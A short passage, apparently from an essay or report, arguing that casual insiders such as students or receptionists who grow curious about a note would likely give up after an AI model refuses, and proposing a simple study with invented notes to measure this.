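That argument is strongest for attackers willing to go to some trouble. In the valley, the likelier culprit is a student or receptionist who becomes curious while working with a note and asks the model already open on the screen. Many such people would probably not install another model to find out. No study described here has tested this, but one could do so fairly easily by using invented notes and measuring how many users give up after a refusal and how many try again elsewhere.
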